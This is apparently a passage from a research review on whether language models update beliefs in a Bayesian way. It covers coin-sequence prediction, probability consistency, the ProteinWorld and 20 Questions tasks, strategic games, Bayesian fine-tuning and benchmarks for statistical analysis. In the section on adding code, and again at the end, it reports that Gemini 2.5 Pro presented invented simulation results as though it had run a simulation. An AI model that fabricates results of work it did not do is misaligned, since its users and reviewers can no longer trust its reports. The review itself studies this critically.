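The reply explains well Llama's fast response to a new mean and some of the discounting in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, where the coin did change. It may also explain the preference for heads, because a language model predicts what people write about coins, and writers may mention heads more often than tails.

Comparing the coin experiments gives some further support. By a rough calculation, a predictor with γ = 0.91 would have a gap of about 0.03 bits after 256 throws of a fixed coin, and a lower γ would make the gap larger. Chlon and colleagues' Qwen models had gaps of only 0.020 and 0.011 bits, so they must have used more of the sequence than any of Gupta and colleagues' fitted values would allow. The two experiments used different models, but a Bayesian predictor that allows for changes would also rely on more of the past when the source stays the same. Testing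 one model on both fixed and changing coins would show whether it makes this adjustment.

Other violations are harder to explain this way. GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3 on short coin continuations, although both learned from ordered text. Falck and colleagues suspect the cause is instruction tuning, which trains a model to give preferred answers instead of predicting text. The loss identity no longer applies after this tuning, so there is less reason to expect Bayesian forecasts for any distribution of text.

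The reply could also fit any model's behavior. A model that predicts one word at a time assigns a probability to every sequence, and its predictions are trivially Bayes-optimal if we assume that those probabilities describe the true source. The reply is therefore informative only if the prior comes from the training text and not from the model's own behavior. Researchers could estimate from a large body of text how often lists like those in the prompts change their source, then calculate how quickly a model should discount old examples.

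Existing results make it doubtful that all models would pass. Among models with pretraining only, the best-fitting γ ranged from 0.33 to 0.88, which caps the total weight of past throws at 1.5 for the lowest γ and 8 for the highest. The models' training texts differ, but probably not enough to justify weighting the same coin throws so differently. So at least some of these models are probably far from Bayes-optimal on such prompts, even for their own training text.

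## Do language models pick and apply the right method when they can reason and use tools?

People usually ask a language model for a stated probability or a finished analysis, not for its next-word probabilities. A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can keep partial results in its text. Some models can also write a program, run it and read the output. With these abilities, recent models solve small Bayesian problems almost exactly when the prompt states the prior and the likelihoods. When the prompt contains only data and a question, the model also has to choose a suitable method, which is harder to test.

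### Do stated probabilities fit together?

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, examined whether language models' stated probabilities were consistent, how closely the models' updated beliefs matched Bayes's rule, and how much any errors worsened the models' choice of experiments.

To check consistency, they looked for a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, someone can sell it a one-dollar bet on each for a total of $1.10 and will have to pay out only $1. The researchers tested for three kinds of inconsistency:

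- The probabilities of an event and its opposite don't add up to one.
- A narrow event gets a higher probability than a broader event that includes it.
- Two wordings of the same question get different probabilities.

Ten scenarios of each kind drew on forecasting questions about politics, markets and other current events. The models tested were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. When each question came in a separate chat, violation rates were above 50 percent for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini gave a 60 percent chance that Russia would control at least 70 percent of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80 percent chance that it would control at least 75 percent. When the related questions came in one chat, violations fell to 10 percent of scenarios for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

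The high rates are partly due to a strict test, which counted any difference as a violation. The models' answers contained some randomness, so a model whose answers varied by a few points between chats would often fail. But some violations were large. Gemini gave a 35 percent probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88 percent probability that it would not. The low rates in a single chat are also less impressive because a model that can see its earlier answer only has to subtract it from 100.

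Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much a model's separate answers have in common. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then used some of the answers to estimate a single hidden degree of belief for each case, and used that estimate to predict the other answers.

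For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Less capable models were much less predictable and were more affected by how a decision was framed. A strong model's answers can therefore break the rules of probability in some details and still mostly reflect a single underlying estimate, which may be wrong.

### Updating without written reasoning

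To score a model's updating, researchers need a correct posterior to compare it with. Filbry and colleagues obtained one in two games.

In 20 Questions, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. No one knows the true probability of every answer for every animal, so the researchers asked the model for these probabilities and combined them using Bayes's rule. Comparing the model's beliefs with the result tests whether those beliefs are consistent with the probabilities it gave.

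The other game, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model. Each world contains eight fictional proteins with eight traits, and the model can choose among six experiments. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of each trait for each protein, and how experimental results depend on the traits. After each result, the model outputs a new probability for every protein. The names and numbers are new in each world, so the model can't recall the answers from its training text.

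A smaller example with four proteins shows the calculation. One experiment gives a trait value of −1.47. For Xylocorein, this trait is normally distributed with mean −0.78 and variance 0.43, so the density at the observed value is 0.354. For Nebulase, with mean 0.94 and variance 0.81, the density is 0.012. The value practically rules out the other two proteins. Since all four were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 29 to 1 in favor of Xylocorein, and its posterior probability is 0.967.

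Without written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It ranked the proteins correctly, but its odds were less than 2 to 1. The error adds 0.46 bits to its expected log loss.

The researchers tested five models this way: Qwen2.5-32B, Phi-4, Qwen3.6-35B and two versions of Gemma 4. In both games, all five were far from the correct posterior after only a few experiments. The weaker models did no better than random guessing in ProteinWorld and almost never identified the animal in 20 Questions. To measure how much these errors mattered in practice, the researchers also ran a Bayesian agent that updated exactly and chose its own experiments. By the end, this agent gave the correct answer a probability more than 30 percentage points higher than any of the models did.

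Small transformers in earlier experiments updated almost optimally in a single pass, but they had trained on millions of sequences from the same task family and could store its rules in their weights. In ProteinWorld, a general-purpose model has to read the rules of a new task family from the prompt and apply them immediately. Without written reasoning, it must do both within the computation that produces the answer.

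### Adding reasoning, then code

Three of the five models have a reasoning mode, and turning it on greatly improved their updating. In ProteinWorld, their divergence from the correct posterior was close to zero regardless of the number of experiments, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian agent. In the four-protein example, Gemma calculated each density and got exactly 0.967. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic slips or cases where a model ran out of tokens before rescaling the probabilities. The models also rechecked correct answers for thousands of tokens, which would take a lot of compute in a long series of experiments.

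The improvement in 20 Questions was smaller. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the three, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Filbry and colleagues then made ProteinWorld harder by making the traits depend on one another nonlinearly and adding noise to the experiments. No formula gives the likelihoods in this version. The usual way to estimate them is *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws many random sets of traits for each protein and averages the probability of the observed results.

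Gemini 2.5 Pro chose simulation, the method the problem needed, without being told to. It had no way to run a simulation, but it reported invented results as though it had run one. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it replaced the hidden traits with their averages and ruled out two proteins that were still quite likely. With access to Python, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples per protein. The table shows its answers for one four-protein world after two experiments.

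| Method | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented simulation | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.847 |
| Rough approximation | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| With code | 0.372 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.266 |
| Researchers' simulation | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.261 |

The zeros can't be corrected later, because under Bayes's rule no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. Filbry and colleagues attribute the small differences between the last two rows to random sampling in both simulations. A million samples leave very little noise, so most of the noise probably comes from the researchers' own simulation. Across all the test worlds, Gemini with code matched the Bayesian agent.

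Not every model invents results. Gemma 4 31B couldn't run code, so it went straight to an approximation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than a year old by October 2026, and the other models were fairly small, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

Gemini selected the right method before it was able to apply it. But the prompt specified the prior and the likelihoods, which an analyst with real data has to choose, so Gemini only had to choose how to calculate the posterior.

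The results also affect how much work engineers should leave to the model. BED-LLM, a system by Choudhury and colleagues, uses the model only to estimate how likely each answer is for one animal at a time, while ordinary code tracks the probability of each animal. The code then picks the question with the highest *expected information gain*, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty on average. With eight equally likely animals, a question that splits them four and four gains 1 bit, while one that separates one animal from the other seven gains 0.54 bits.

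Filbry and colleagues compared BED-LLM with a single prompt that told the model to carry out the whole procedure itself. The prompt worked about as well as BED-LLM with the three reasoning models. The researchers still recommend keeping an explicit record of the current beliefs, so that the beliefs stay consistent from one chat to the next and people can inspect them.

### When exact updating gives worse answers

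Consistent updating doesn't guarantee good conclusions. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to incorporate evidence into its beliefs. It measured how far each result departed from an exact Bayesian update based on the model's own stated priors and likelihoods. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others appeared to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task than exact Bayesian calculation did.

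Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. Suppose five news reports claim that a company is about to be sold, and a model judges each report four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the model treats the reports as independent, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. But if all five reports repeat one source, the evidence justifies a factor of only 4. A cautious rule that multiplies the odds by 10 violates Bayes's rule under the model's stated assumptions, but its answer is much closer to correct.

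ProteinWorld avoids this problem by stating the correct likelihoods in the prompt. Its results are therefore good evidence that reasoning models can do Bayesian calculations, but weak evidence that they would draw sound conclusions from real reports or experiments. To do that, a model also has to judge how strong each piece of evidence is and whether it repeats earlier evidence.

### Long interactions

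A model may also update well at first and then get worse. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game:

- In repeated two-player games, the model had to work out its opponent's strategy from past moves.
- In a form of poker, it had to infer the other players' cards from their bets.
- In The Chameleon, players give one-word clues to a secret word, and the others try to identify the one player who doesn't know it.

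The researchers asked the models what they believed about the hidden facts and trained linear probes to read those facts from the activations. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the stated beliefs.

One measure of updating is the correlation between each change in a belief's log odds and the change that Bayes's rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* introduced this measure and found that larger and more capable pretrained models update more consistently. In the strategic games, the correlation for beliefs read by probes started well above that for stated beliefs. It then fell to less than half its initial value by round ten of the repeated games and by the third turn of the other two games. In the repeated games, Llama's beliefs at first moved by about the right amount but later moved too little.

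Part of this decline may come from the measurement. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 70 percent of the time and another plays it 30 percent of the time. In any round, seeing A multiplies the odds that the opponent is the first type by 7/3. That moves a belief of 0.50 to 0.70, but a belief of 0.97 only to 0.987. A probe that can't distinguish 0.97 from 0.987 will record too small an update. Updating also got worse in the stated beliefs, which don't depend on a probe, though a model may round the numbers it states.

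Filbry and colleagues found no such decline in ProteinWorld when the models could reason. Both teams included the earlier results or moves in the prompt, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the difference. In the repeated games, the prompt required an answer of only a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning. That may explain much of the difference, but the models, tasks and number of rounds also differed.

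Good beliefs also didn't reliably lead to good moves. In the repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best move given the belief that a probe read from the model's activations. In about 95 percent of games, that move had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. When they wrote the belief into the prompt, the models played differently but did not consistently earn more.

In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found a related error in two-player poker. Llama 3.1 70B's 1,084 stated beliefs were closer to the probabilities implied by the cards alone than to a posterior that also used the opponent's actions. The difference was only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1.

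### Training a model to update

Researchers can also train a language model to update its beliefs better. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a flight recommendation task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, later published in *Nature Communications*. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It then sees which flight the user preferred. The user weighs the four features the same way throughout, so each choice is evidence about the next one. According to Google Research's blog post about the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often use simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

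Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a model to imitate the flight recommendations of a Bayesian assistant, which updates a posterior over the user's preferences. They trained another copy on the flights users actually preferred. They conclude that language models can learn reasoning skills from examples and apply them in new domains.

Imitating an assistant that is sometimes wrong could work better than training on the users' actual choices, because the assistant's recommendations are a less noisy guide to the best choice. Suppose the evidence so far gives the three flights probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The user will choose something other than the first flight half the time, whereas the assistant will always recommend the first. Its recommendations don't show how close the alternatives were, however. With unlimited data, training on the users' choices would also lead to Bayes-optimal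 forecasts, by the loss identity.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined what the training had changed in these models, focusing on Gemma 2 9B. The copy that learned from the assistant agreed with the assistant's recommendations 84 percent of the time, and the copy that learned from users' choices did so 69 percent of the time. The original model was close to chance (33 percent). This comparison favors the first copy because it was trained to imitate the assistant.

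When the assistant-trained copy disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second and last choices average probabilities of 52 and 17 percent. For the other copy, the figures were 48 and 26 percent. Changing the order of the earlier rounds had no significant effect on either copy's accuracy, as Bayes's rule requires for a user with fixed preferences.

Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained copies, more accurately in the assistant-trained one. When they transferred that copy's internal beliefs to the other copy, the other copy's choices matched the assistant's more often, but still less often than the assistant-trained copy's did. Training on the assistant's recommendations therefore seems to have improved both the beliefs and how the model used them to choose. This is encouraging for closing the gap between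 beliefs and moves in the strategic games, but the detailed evidence comes from a single task. Beliefs were transferred only within the flight task, so the experiment can't show whether the same internal beliefs would support updating in another domain.

### Choosing a test or an estimator

In all of these tasks, researchers decided in advance what the model should estimate. An analyst who starts with a dataset and a question has to decide that too, then choose a suitable statistical test or estimator.

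Suppose a study measures ten patients before and after a treatment. The average rises by 2, the individual changes have a standard deviation of 2, and the measurements vary between patients with a standard deviation of 10. The right method is a paired t-test, which compares each patient with themselves:

$$t=\frac{2}{2/\sqrt{10}}=3.16,\qquad p\approx0.01$$

A t-test for two separate groups of ten uses the variation between patients instead:

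$$t=\frac{2}{10\sqrt{2/10}}=0.45,\qquad p\approx0.66$$

The same 20 numbers give strong evidence of a change in one analysis and almost none in the other.

To choose the right test for a spreadsheet of paired measurements, a model has to recall the textbook rule and also identify that each patient appears twice. Whether two columns are paired depends on how someone collected the data, and the only evidence may be the column names or a written description. This differs from selection inside a single pass of a network, where the examples themselves contained the evidence about the noise level and the network adjusted its predictions without naming a method.

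Benchmarks for statistical work range from recall to open-ended analysis, and *StatEval* (2025) is closer to recall. Its foundational part contains 22,262 undergraduate and graduate problems, including proofs, calculations and multiple-choice questions. A high score on these problems is evidence of statistical knowledge, but not of the ability to recognize which method a new dataset requires.

*AIRepr* (2025), which evaluates whether language models' data analyses are reproducible, draws on three collections that are closer to practice. StatQA has 11,623 tasks on descriptive statistics, correlation and three kinds of statistical test. QRData pairs 411 questions with data from textbooks, online courses and academic papers. DiscoveryBench includes 239 test tasks from real scientific work, many of which require exploring the data to find the right approach.

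Scoring gets harder as tasks become more realistic. *DARE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 analyses in the programming language R. The verified answers come from running existing scripts, and language models then wrote questions that a user might have asked. The answers are reliable for those scripts, but a question written from a finished analysis may hint at the method. A model that chose another defensible method could also get a different number and lose credit.

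*StatABench* (2026) combines specific tasks, such as comparing variances or analyzing a randomized comparison of two options, with open-ended modeling reports. A language model grades the reports, which allows for more than one good answer, but the grader may make the same mistakes as the model it grades. BLADE, an earlier benchmark, instead compares a language model's choice of variables, transformations and statistical models with experts' choices.

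Choosing the wrong quantity to estimate can be a more serious error than choosing the wrong test. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines whether code written by language models accounts for how past decisions affected the recorded outcomes. Suppose 40 percent of a hospital's patients would die without treatment and 10 percent with it, and the hospital treated 80 out of 100. Its records then show 16 deaths. A model that predicts a 16 percent risk describes the records correctly, but a doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know that the risk without treatment is 40 percent, and a better regression method would not correct this mistake.

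Single runs can also misrepresent a model's reliability. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* notes that earlier studies have shown that language models' analyses depend on how the request is worded. Models with the same average accuracy can also make different kinds of error. If a model picks the right method in 80 percent of independent runs on every dataset, the majority choice of five runs is right 94 percent of the time. Repeating the analysis doesn't help if the model is always right on 80 percent of datasets and always wrong on the rest. Experimenters have to run the model several times on each dataset to distinguish these cases.

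A model's written explanation makes its choice of method easier to check, but it doesn't prove that the model used that method. Gemini described a suitable simulation and reported its results without running anything. A reviewer therefore needs the code and its actual output. An experimenter could also test whether the choice depends on the data by removing the pairing from a dataset, leaving the question unchanged, and checking whether the model switches to a different test.
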